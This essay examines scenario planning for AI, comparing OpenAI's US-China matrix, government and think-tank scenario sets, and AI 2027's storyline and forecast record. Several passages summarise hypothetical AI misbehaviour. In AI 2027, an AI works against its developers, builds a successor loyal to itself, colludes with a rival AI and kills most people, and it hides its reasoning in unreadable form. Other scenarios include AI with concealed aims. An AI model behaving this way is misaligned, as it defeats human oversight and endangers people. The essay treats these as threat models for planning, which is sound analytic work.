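Planners then interview the people who will use the scenarios. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, advise planners to look for the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy assumes but nobody has written down. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers yielded 15 such assumptions, and the managers picked three or four to question. They had previously asked what would happen if sales fell by a tenth or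 more, but now asked what could happen to the crops Fazer buys. In one of the resulting scenarios, the company's measures against climate change failed. At Unum, an insurer, the strategy team found that executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption from AI. The article doesn't name a decision that either company changed, and one of its four writers works at Fazer and another at Unum, so they had little reason to dwell on failures.

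Brannen doesn't name a decision either. He concludes that the US "has a clear path to sustained global AI leadership" but should not underestimate China. That conclusion could interest a senator voting on power lines or an OpenAI executive choosing a site for a data centre, but they would need different scenarios, because the senator can make permits easier to get, while the executive mostly has to treat permits as a driving force.

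His two-year time span is also unusually short. GO-Science recommends at least five years and usually ten to twenty. A shorter span is defensible because AI moves faster than most subjects, but it changes what counts as uncertain. Companies have already ordered or started building much of the computing capacity that America will have in two years, so that capacity is closer to a predetermined element. A commentary from a Chinese perspective, published by a blogger alongside Brannen's text, describes China's shortage of advanced chips as a problem of five to ten years. If that is right, a two-year window covers the period when China is weakest.

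### Listing and sorting the driving forces

The planners then list the driving forces. Many group them under the headings political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental, mainly to check for categories they have missed. GO-Science wants each entry to include a direction, so "sustained economic growth in China" is better than "the economy".

Workshop participants place each force on a grid by importance and certainty. The organisation should act now on the predetermined elements, which are important and fairly certain. The critical uncertainties, which are important but uncertain, go through to the next step. The group monitors minor forces whose outcome is uncertain and drops the rest.

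Brannen mentions plenty of material for such a grid but doesn't sort it. His first sentence treats it as settled that only two countries can build AI at scale. It also looks fairly certain that the Chinese government wants to make its own chips. It is uncertain whether it will succeed, whether American companies will get enough electricity, whether Washington will relax its export controls and whether foreign customers will trust Chinese suppliers. Very little of the material is social. He mentions trust and the political volatility of democracies, but not lost jobs, public hostility to AI or accidents caused by it.

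### Choosing the axes

GO-Science suggests starting this step with at least ten critical uncertainties. The group rewrites each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sorts the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and picks the most important line from each. In the toolkit's facilitation worksheet, the group makes this choice by vote. The two chosen lines become the axes of the two-by-two matrix.

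The factors used to build the futures should be independent of each other. If a baker built four futures by combining high or low flour prices with high or low supermarket bread prices, two of them would hardly ever happen, because the two prices rise and fall together.

DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* describes OpenAI's original diagram, in which the horizontal axis is America's relative computing capacity and the vertical axis is the adoption and spread of American AI.

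| | US compute falls behind | US compute pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI spreads widely** | The US Standard | America's AI Century |
| **Chinese AI spreads instead** | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | China's AI+ World |

In America's AI Century, the US solves its power and permitting problems and leads in models and customers. In The US Standard, American construction slows, but customers abroad still choose American AI because they trust it and because of their governments' alliances. In China's AI+ World, America keeps building while China wins customers with cheap, adaptable models. In Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown put China ahead in models, chips and adoption.

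The matrix's vertical axis measures almost the same thing as the outcome of the contest. America leads in both top scenarios and China in both bottom ones, so China would win two of the four whatever the evidence. DataFunTalk presents this as a finding, saying that China "could win in two of the scenarios". A reader could easily take that to mean even odds, since a matrix gives an unlikely future as much space as a likely one.

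The horizontal axis combines two uncertainties, whether America builds data centres and whether China learns to make advanced chips. If both succeed or both fail, America's relative position hardly changes, so the matrix puts a world with abundant computing power in the same place as a world with very little. Brannen seems aware that the Chinese uncertainty matters, because he lists Chinese progress on compute first among three things for readers to monitor, ahead of market share in each country and adoption within the US and China.

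The two axes also depend on each other, because every answer an AI model gives a customer uses compute. A country short of compute will struggle to supply the world with AI.

### Writing the stories and checking them

The GO-Science worksheet gives participants 15 minutes for each of the four futures. Someone then writes up each future, perhaps as a day in one person's life or a set of invented headlines.

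Unum's workshop was more demanding. The strategy team handed out cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that it displaces workers on a large scale. Each group had to work out a sequence of events that could lead to its outcomes by 2040, ten years beyond the company's strategy. A language model then turned the results into narratives. The article estimates that AI cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 40 per cent at Unum and by half at Fazer. But the sequence of events matters more than the prose, because planners discover contradictions in a future by working out how it could happen.

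Brannen's scenarios are only one or two sentences each, so there is little to check for consistency. Even so, The US Standard has a gap. Brannen explains why foreign customers would want American AI but not what computers would run it after construction in the US has slowed. American companies might build in allied countries or make their models much cheaper to run, and a government would prepare differently for each.

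Another weakness of Global AI with Chinese Characteristics is that it relies on a change in American policy, Chinese breakthroughs and an economic slowdown, all within two years. Shell's planners made their "three miracles" scenario implausible on purpose, so that managers would give it up. But this is the scenario in which Brannen's American readers lose the most, and its implausibility makes it too easy for them to dismiss.

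GO-Science also warns against names that favour one future. "America's AI Century" would not pass.

### One matrix out of 28

Suppose a planner has eight candidate uncertainties. Three come from Brannen, who uses two as axes and also mentions whether China can make its own advanced chips. The other five come from GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026): how fast AI improves, whether it stays under human control, whether openly released models keep up with closed ones, how much human work AI replaces, and whether governments cooperate.

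Eight uncertainties can be paired in 28 ways, and each pair gives a matrix of four worlds. That makes 112 possible worlds, of which Brannen describes four. For each of the 112, the writer also has to assume something about the six uncertainties that are not on the axes. America's AI Century, for example, could come with full employment, or with mass redundancies and a government elected to shut the data centres.

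A planner at the same lab could just as well choose control and cooperation:

| | The US and China agree on limits | They compete without limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers can control advanced AI** | *Licensed growth*: companies everywhere sell powerful systems that have passed common tests | *Two armouries*: each government takes its best labs' systems for its armed forces |
| **They cannot** | *The long pause*: after a serious accident, both governments ban training above a set size | *Nobody stops*: each side keeps building systems it can't control, for fear of the other |

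A company deciding whether to double its spending on data centres would find nothing in Brannen's four worlds to suggest that more American compute could do harm. In the second matrix, doubling pays off under licensed growth. In the long pause it leaves the company with debts and machines it may not use for training, and if nobody stops, it brings the danger closer. America's AI Century, with its plentiful compute and many customers, could turn into any of the four worlds in the second matrix.

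This matrix also has faults. Its axes are not fully independent, because a frightening accident would make an agreement more likely, and it leaves out who is winning, which would be a trade official's first question. But it would lead to a different discussion from Brannen's. OpenAI wants faster construction in the US, and another issue of The Prompt is titled "Why We Need to Build, Baby, Build". Brannen's axes suit that argument, whether or not he chose them for that reason.

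The OECD (2024) got quite different results from the same tool when it crossed safety and responsibility with inclusion and access. Its four futures were an ideal, a worst case and two in which the world achieves one aim at the expense of the other. When both axes run from bad to good, readers know which future to prefer before they read the scenarios. GO-Science tells planners to expect most futures to have both appealing and disturbing features.

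FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide that traces the 2x2 technique to Global Business Network, says the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. That description fits Brannen's set well, since each of his futures is today's rivalry with one side further ahead.

### Combining more than two uncertainties

In 2023, GO-Science built its own AI scenarios using morphological analysis instead of a two-by-two matrix. It started with five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, giving 32 possible combinations. It then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties and ruled out pairs that could not occur together. Each impossible pair eliminated eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. More than seventy experts took part in the project.

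The 2026 edition, written with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5. Reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are separate matters, so GO-Science split them. It groups the five new scenarios by how far the technology has got in 2030:

- Progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In *Slow Burn* it causes little disruption. In *Open Frontier* freely available models nearly match the best closed ones, which spreads both the benefits and the means of attack.
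- Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In *Augmented Growth* people stay involved in most work, and allies share safety standards. In *Transformation Economy* companies replace large numbers of office workers, and the profits largely go abroad.
- Progress accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. In *Take-Off*, the only scenario here, AI systems have concealed aims and control of critical systems.

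This grouping lets a ministry hold the technology constant. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, so the differences between them come from how employers and governments use it. GO-Science also leaves out new action by the British government, so officials can add their own policies and compare the results. Brannen, by contrast, builds American choices about export controls into futures meant for American readers.

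GO-Science admits to some gaps in its scenarios. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, which leaves out a future where hospitals and courts refuse to use highly capable AI. No scenario combines fast AI progress with a good outcome. Nor does progress stop in any of them, since even the lowest capability score means systems much better than those of 2026.

For *The future of AI*, staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, listed 25 factors and cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. They then defined each remaining factor precisely enough that it could be judged with a yes or no. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A "multilateral agreement"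 must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible sets of answers. Its staff removed the sets they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. The centre gives its reasons, so anyone can dispute them. One rule excludes an arms race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research. This rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It is doubtful, because governments can race for a technology before it is proven. Another rule excludes futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The centre says it left these out because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely.

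A third rule excludes any world without an international agreement where one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and America's lead over China is less than a year. Applied literally, this covers every future without an agreement in which a Chinese company is at least a year ahead, because America then has no lead. The centre doesn't discuss this effect, which rules out roughly the future that Brannen calls Global AI with Chinese Characteristics.

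The centre published five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. Which ending occurs often depends on one event. In Plateau, a leading company bets on an enormous training run. If the results disappoint, investors leave and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. If the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers exploit the uncensored versions. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after feedback from outside experts they added an ending with a long, tense standoff.

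Canada's set of futures comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About thirty officials, researchers and industry representatives attended. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gives 30 futures, of which the workshop considered five.

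In *AI Stall*, AI in 2030 is barely better than today's but more reliable. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI is close to human level and nobody knows whether a sudden jump is coming. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. In *Hypercompetition*, two or more powers control superintelligent AI. In *Hyperpower*, only one power does, and in *Rogue ASI* (artificial superintelligence), nobody does.

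Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They think human control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely, but include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They also want readers to see that it could still lead to war or tyranny. They skip the stage at which AI merely equals people, reasoning that many copies working together would soon surpass them. If they are wrong, their scenarios omit a period that could last years, which GO-Science covers with two of its five scenarios.

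Their choice of futures suits a security service looking for dangers, but it can't show how likely those dangers are. Agreement between the sets of futures is also weak evidence, because the same people worked on several of them. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts, including Cass-Beggs, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Jeff Alstott of RAND.

### How many scenarios to write

Two scenarios are easy to remember and compare, and they suit a decision that depends on one uncertainty. They also suit persuasion, because readers tend to see one future to seek and one to avoid. An Anthropic post about what America must do to stay ahead of China presents two scenarios for 2028. Both assume that transformative AI has arrived by then, so they don't help readers who doubt that it will.

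In *The Art of the Long View*, Schwartz warned against using three scenarios, because people take the middle one for the forecast. Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures are easy to misread this way.

A set of four futures has no middle one to default to, and the two-by-two matrix ensures that they differ on two important uncertainties. But planners must fill all four corners, even when one is dull or barely possible. Choosing about five futures from a longer list lets them skip such corners and include a third or fourth uncertainty. The drawback is that readers can't see at a glance why these five were chosen and must trust whoever chose them.

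Larger sets work better as a reference library than as material for a meeting. RAND has explored eight long-run geopolitical outcomes of artificial general intelligence. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming readers, but a board comparing four strategies across ten futures would still have forty cases to discuss. It would probably do better to pick the few that threaten its current plan, much as Unum kept its ghost scenario and added three that contradicted it.

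### The case for using scenarios on AI risk

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risks from AI, argues that people planning for those risks should use scenarios because prediction has worked poorly. Researchers who surveyed AI experts about the future of their field got answers that varied widely and shifted with the wording of the questions. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the predictions only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different questions, was more favorable but still found AI harder to forecast than most subjects. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and superhuman AI has no precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute also had AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, debate the risk of extinction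 for months, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should test strategies against several futures and use these to find the questions most worth forecasting. It also argues for combining uncertainties, because they interact. Crossing three possible dates for artificial general intelligence with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty, for example, gives nine futures. Most people worried about risk would choose twenty years over five if they considered only the date, but they might prefer five if safety were easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

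The group wants planners to describe good outcomes as well as disasters. It calls these "theories of victory" and says that a good one should keep reducing the danger. Even a constant 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, since the chance of getting through a hundred such years is 0.99 to the hundredth power.

Convergence Analysis acknowledges the practical difficulties. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had five variables, which combined in 486 ways. They examined most of the variables one at a time, which misses the interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts for forecasts and looking for clusters, so their scenarios are only as reliable as expert forecasts, which Convergence Analysis distrusts.

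A more serious objection is that scenario planners still need probabilities. Few strategies work in every future, so planners have to decide which futures are more likely, as Convergence Analysis accepts. They also judge likelihood earlier, when they choose which futures to consider. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations decline to give likelihoods, but both ruled out some combinations as implausible, which treats their probability as close to zero.

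It is easier to decide that a future is likely enough to prepare for than to decide whether its chance is 10 or 30 per cent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to ignore AI at or beyond human level even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years. A 5 per cent chance is enough to justify cheap precautions, such as drawing up an emergency plan. But it doesn't tell a government how to divide a fixed budget between retraining workers and preventing a rogue superintelligence, because that depends on how likely the two futures are relative to each other. Convergence Analysis shows that forecasts about AI have been poor, but offers no evidence that people who plan with scenarios make better decisions.

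## Writing one detailed future: AI 2027 and its record

Brannen's four futures fit on about a page. *AI 2027* took more than a year to produce and describes one future, much of it month by month, with forecasts in a side panel and five research supplements. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained the detail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said many people had warned that AI might take over but hadn't worked through what that would look like. Writing a storyline scenario requires working this out, and readers who disagree can point to the month in which they think the story goes wrong.

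### The forerunner of 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story running to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted that AI models would reason in writing before answering, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each question, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that there would be sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.

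*AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo also got many things wrong in his 2021 scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the scenario's publication date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the years since. Both assessments come from people who worked on the sequel, and one good result could be luck that stands out because few people go back to the 2021 predictions that failed. The export control prediction is still impressive, because the controls depended on a government's decision and Kokotajlo couldn't have predicted them by extending a trend line.

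OpenAI hired him the following year, which limited what he could publish. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to write the sequel.

### Building the story step by step

The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started over. Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined later that year, Romeo Dean worked out the figures for computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

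The theft of an AI model in AI 2027 shows how one step in the story leads to the next. In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its leading lab, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. Both labs are fictional. AI 2027 considers what China's rulers would do in that position, and has them pool the country's AI research. Chinese spies think they can steal a model from OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Instead of taking Agent-1 immediately, they wait for a better model and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

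The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Both sides then move forces around Taiwan. A reader who thinks the spies would have struck earlier can change that decision and work out how 2027 would change.

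AI 2027 also attaches numbers to each step. The most important is a multiplier for research speed. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

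To set a date for each milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help. If a step would take people four years alone, and AI made them ten times as fast on average, the step would take about five months. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and is far better than anyone at every mental task by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this final stretch could plausibly go five times slower or faster, so a year's progress could take ten weeks or five years.

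Lifland told AXRP that the team calculated the computing figures in AI 2027 early and wrote the story to fit them. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late and mostly explained the team's reasoning rather than setting the story's date. During the project, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028, but the story kept its date. Delaying the story's events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

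### Surprises and endings

A writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a future that has too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It is always unlikely to happen in the next month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.97^24). Lifland thinks the team probably included too few shocks, but adding more would let critics pick out any one of them as absurd.

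The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower has told the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the first ending Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and becomes indispensable to the government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate an apparent peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves. In 2030 the AI they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

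The team wrote the second ending afterwards, starting from the same committee. OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and keeps control of its systems. Humanity survives, though Lifland concedes that a few people may hold a great deal of power.

He said the team tried for some time to write a better version, in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months and the world allowed for it, but they couldn't make the politics believable. Their failure may reflect their own assumptions as much as the world, but it shows a practical benefit of writing a scenario as a story. The writer has to explain why Beijing and Washington would both agree to a long pause, which a policy paper can recommend without explaining.

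### Whether a scenario should carry odds

Planners in Shell's tradition still ask only that scenarios be plausible and refuse to give odds. They worry first that if a board hears one future has a 60 per cent chance and another 15, it will prepare for the first and forget the second, and so return to relying on a single forecast. The numbers can also have little basis. In 1972, nobody had a record of past oil embargoes from which to estimate how often they happen. Arguing over whether the chance was 20 or 30 per cent would also have distracted Shell's directors from the producing countries' motives.

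Forecasters reply that a planner who claims only that a scenario is plausible can never be wrong, and so never learns from mistakes. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and say that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Shell's history supports them. If its planners had put odds on a range of oil prices in January 1973, historians could have settled long ago how well they foresaw the oil shock.

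*AI 2027* is a compromise between the two. Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely answer on the main points, such as timing, whether AI would share human goals and how involved the government would get. They filled in the rest with details they knew were unlikely. He puts the chance that AI ends up with the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

This is reasonable, because odds on the whole story would be useless. It includes details whose odds nobody needs to know, such as a committee voting exactly 6–4. But the writers say they aim for predictive accuracy, which commits them to being scored on the main points, unlike a Shell planner who offers a future only to test a decision.

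### The arithmetic of a long story

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it is about 35 per cent.

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, but readers tend to feel that it does. "Spies steal a model from an AI lab" sounds like a vague worry, while "An engineer with gambling debts lets Chinese spies into the servers one Sunday morning" sounds like something that could happen, because the reader can picture it. Every case that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Readers of storyline scenarios are especially prone to it, because the detail that makes the story useful for planning also makes it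 convincing.

The usual reply is that many different stories lead to the same result. If the engineer refuses, the spies can bribe a contractor or break in through a supplier. With six independent routes that each have an 11 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 50 per cent. Lifland makes this argument about the end of the world. The team chose biological weapons because the AI had to kill people somehow in the story, but he thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AIs that don't share human goals.

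The reply is sound, but Lifland's word "overdetermined" applies only after three steps that every route shares. For AI to take over in anything like the way the story describes, it has to become capable enough within a few years, it has to have goals that conflict with ours, and people have to fail to notice or stop it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of such a takeover is at most about 51 per cent, however many weapons the AI could choose from. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the limit is about 13 per cent.

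Kokotajlo and colleagues point out one such weak spot themselves. In their story, AI stops reasoning in English and starts to think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. They say that if AI is still reasoning mostly in honest English when it takes over AI research, people will find it much easier to notice bad intentions, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Critics would do better to argue about assumptions like this than about whether OpenBrain's rivals are three or nine months behind.

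### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026 two of the writers graded the first part of the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its dated claims with events:

| *AI 2027*'s claim for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, and few people used it |
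| Coding agents work more like employees and sometimes save days | Broadly true, though not many people gave them orders through office chat programs |
| A model scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | The best score was 74.5% |
| A leading lab is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leading lab's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
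| The leading lab is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American labs were within about two months of each other |

They checked each numerical claim by working out how fast events had moved relative to the story. OpenAI's value, for example, reached $500 billion about six months after publication instead of the two months in the story, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Overall, they judged that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

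The 65 per cent figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical claims were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent when all 15 claims count equally. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each category equal weight instead, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of what AI could do. This lowered their score, which is some reassurance given that they were grading their own predictions. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August.

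A less involved judge would be better, and the *AI 2027 Tracker* is run by someone with no connection to the writers. It gives each prediction a status, such as "Confirmed" or "Behind", and lists the evidence for and against. AI agents gather the evidence and the owner approves every change. But the tracker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point, so the two sets of grades aren't fully independent.

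AI 2027 was unusual in being somewhat too fast. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The pattern varies with the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88 per cent when the result was 81, but underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

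These scores cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. The team published it in April 2025, so it was predicting only the next few months, largely by extending trends, and at least one claim was already true. The theft of Agent-2 and the AI that deceives its makers are set in 2027, and nobody can score them yet.

### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* drew its most detailed criticism for its model of when AI would automate coding. One version of the model starts from estimates by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, of how long a coding task AI can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The modellers extended the trend until AI could do a lab programmer's whole job.

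The answer depends heavily on whether the doublings keep getting faster. Suppose AI can handle a one-hour task today, and must handle a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, before it can replace a programmer. That requires 11 doublings, which take 44 months at a steady four months each. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, they take about 27 months. At that rate, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, because 4 ÷ 0.1 is 40. The time horizon would then become infinite on the same date whether AI starts from one-hour tasks or one-minute tasks.

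The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this assumption, among others, and Peter Johnson, a less public critic, had already pointed out faults in the model. Lifland accepted some of these objections and corrected the model, which made its median about a year and a half later in July 2025. He rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. The team also found that its model had not produced the curve on its published graph. AI's time horizon was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on that curve and 104 per cent of the pace on a corrected one.

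Lifland is right that faults in a model don't make forecasting worthless, but the critics made the stronger case about the model itself. The writers have since conceded the model's central weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it isn't clear what time horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would.

They added a simpler method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could replace programmers when uplift reached 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

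The starting figure is the weak point here. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which may be too high. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to about September 2027, and starting from 1.2 pushes it back to spring 2029. The writers were somewhat reassured that this method, the time horizon method and a third method based on revenue all gave similar dates, but the same three people chose the inputs to all of them.

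### The dates move out and back

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for doom. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several of these reports had compared the forecasters' old most likely year with a new median. Someone can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later. The complaint is fair, but the scenario's title included the year, and Lifland accepts that this encouraged readers to fix on it.

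Then the forecast dates started moving earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new Anthropic model had impressed him, and he had cut the time horizon he thought AI needed from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August his median was November 2027.

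In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revisited their AI 2027 scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The writers calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), which they reckoned was five months ahead of the scenario.

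They all now think that in 2027 a company will probably have an AI it would choose to keep over the world's best human researchers. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The update is a reason for caution about the model as well as about AI. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. The new forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Applying the same 80 per cent to that range gives an AI-driven factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Kokotajlo has made large revisions before, moving his median date for artificial general intelligence from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020.

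The writers are also campaigning for a pause in AI development, so short timelines help their case. But in 2025 they published longer timelines, even though this made their best-known work look foolish, which suggests that they aren't choosing dates to suit the campaign.

Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings himself, but he thinks people have reacted to them too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR measured only how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Getting from there to an AI that beats experts in every field may depend on collecting data in those other fields, which METR's report doesn't address. People who doubted that step before the report have no new reason to believe in it.

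He also suspects that much of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. If he is right, Anthropic's progress will slow when it can no longer add chips at the same rate. AI 2027's forecast relies on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research on the next AI.

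## Testing a strategy against the scenarios and choosing signposts

To make a decision using scenarios, planners list their options, work out how each would turn out in each scenario, and keep the ones that give acceptable results across them. Practitioners call this wind-tunnelling. Shell's directors ordered a version of it for the group's larger operating companies in 1972.

Planners usually test the current plan first, because people have already committed money and careers to it. If it fails in one future, they ask what change would save it there and how much worse that change would make the plan in the others. Some options, such as protecting a lab's models better against theft, do well in nearly any future. But most big choices do well in some futures and badly in others, so planners need a rule for comparing them.

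### Three strategies in three futures

Suppose a lab is choosing among three strategies for the next five years. It can race, putting nearly all its money into more capable models. It can run a mixed portfolio, splitting the money between capability and safety research. Or it can slow down and prepare, holding back its strongest models while it builds safeguards. The futures, like Anthropic's three, differ in how hard alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) turns out to be. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

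| | Easy | Middling | Very hard | Worst regret | Worst regret without "very hard" | Expected score at odds of 50, 40 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 10 | 3 | −20 | 22 | 4 | 4.2 |
| **Mixed portfolio** | 7 | 7 | −8 | 10 | 3 | 5.5 |
| **Slow and prepare** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3.7 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score in a future and the best score available in that future. If alignment proves very hard, the best available score is 2, from slowing. Racing scores −20, so its regret is 22. Slowing has its worst regret, 7, in the easy future, where it scores 3 and racing scores 10. A lab that wants to minimize its worst regret therefore slows down, because the other options have worst regrets of 10 and 22.

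If the planning group drops the very hard future because someone calls it far-fetched, the worst regrets become 4, 3 and 7. The portfolio then ranks first and slowing last, although the remaining scores have not changed.

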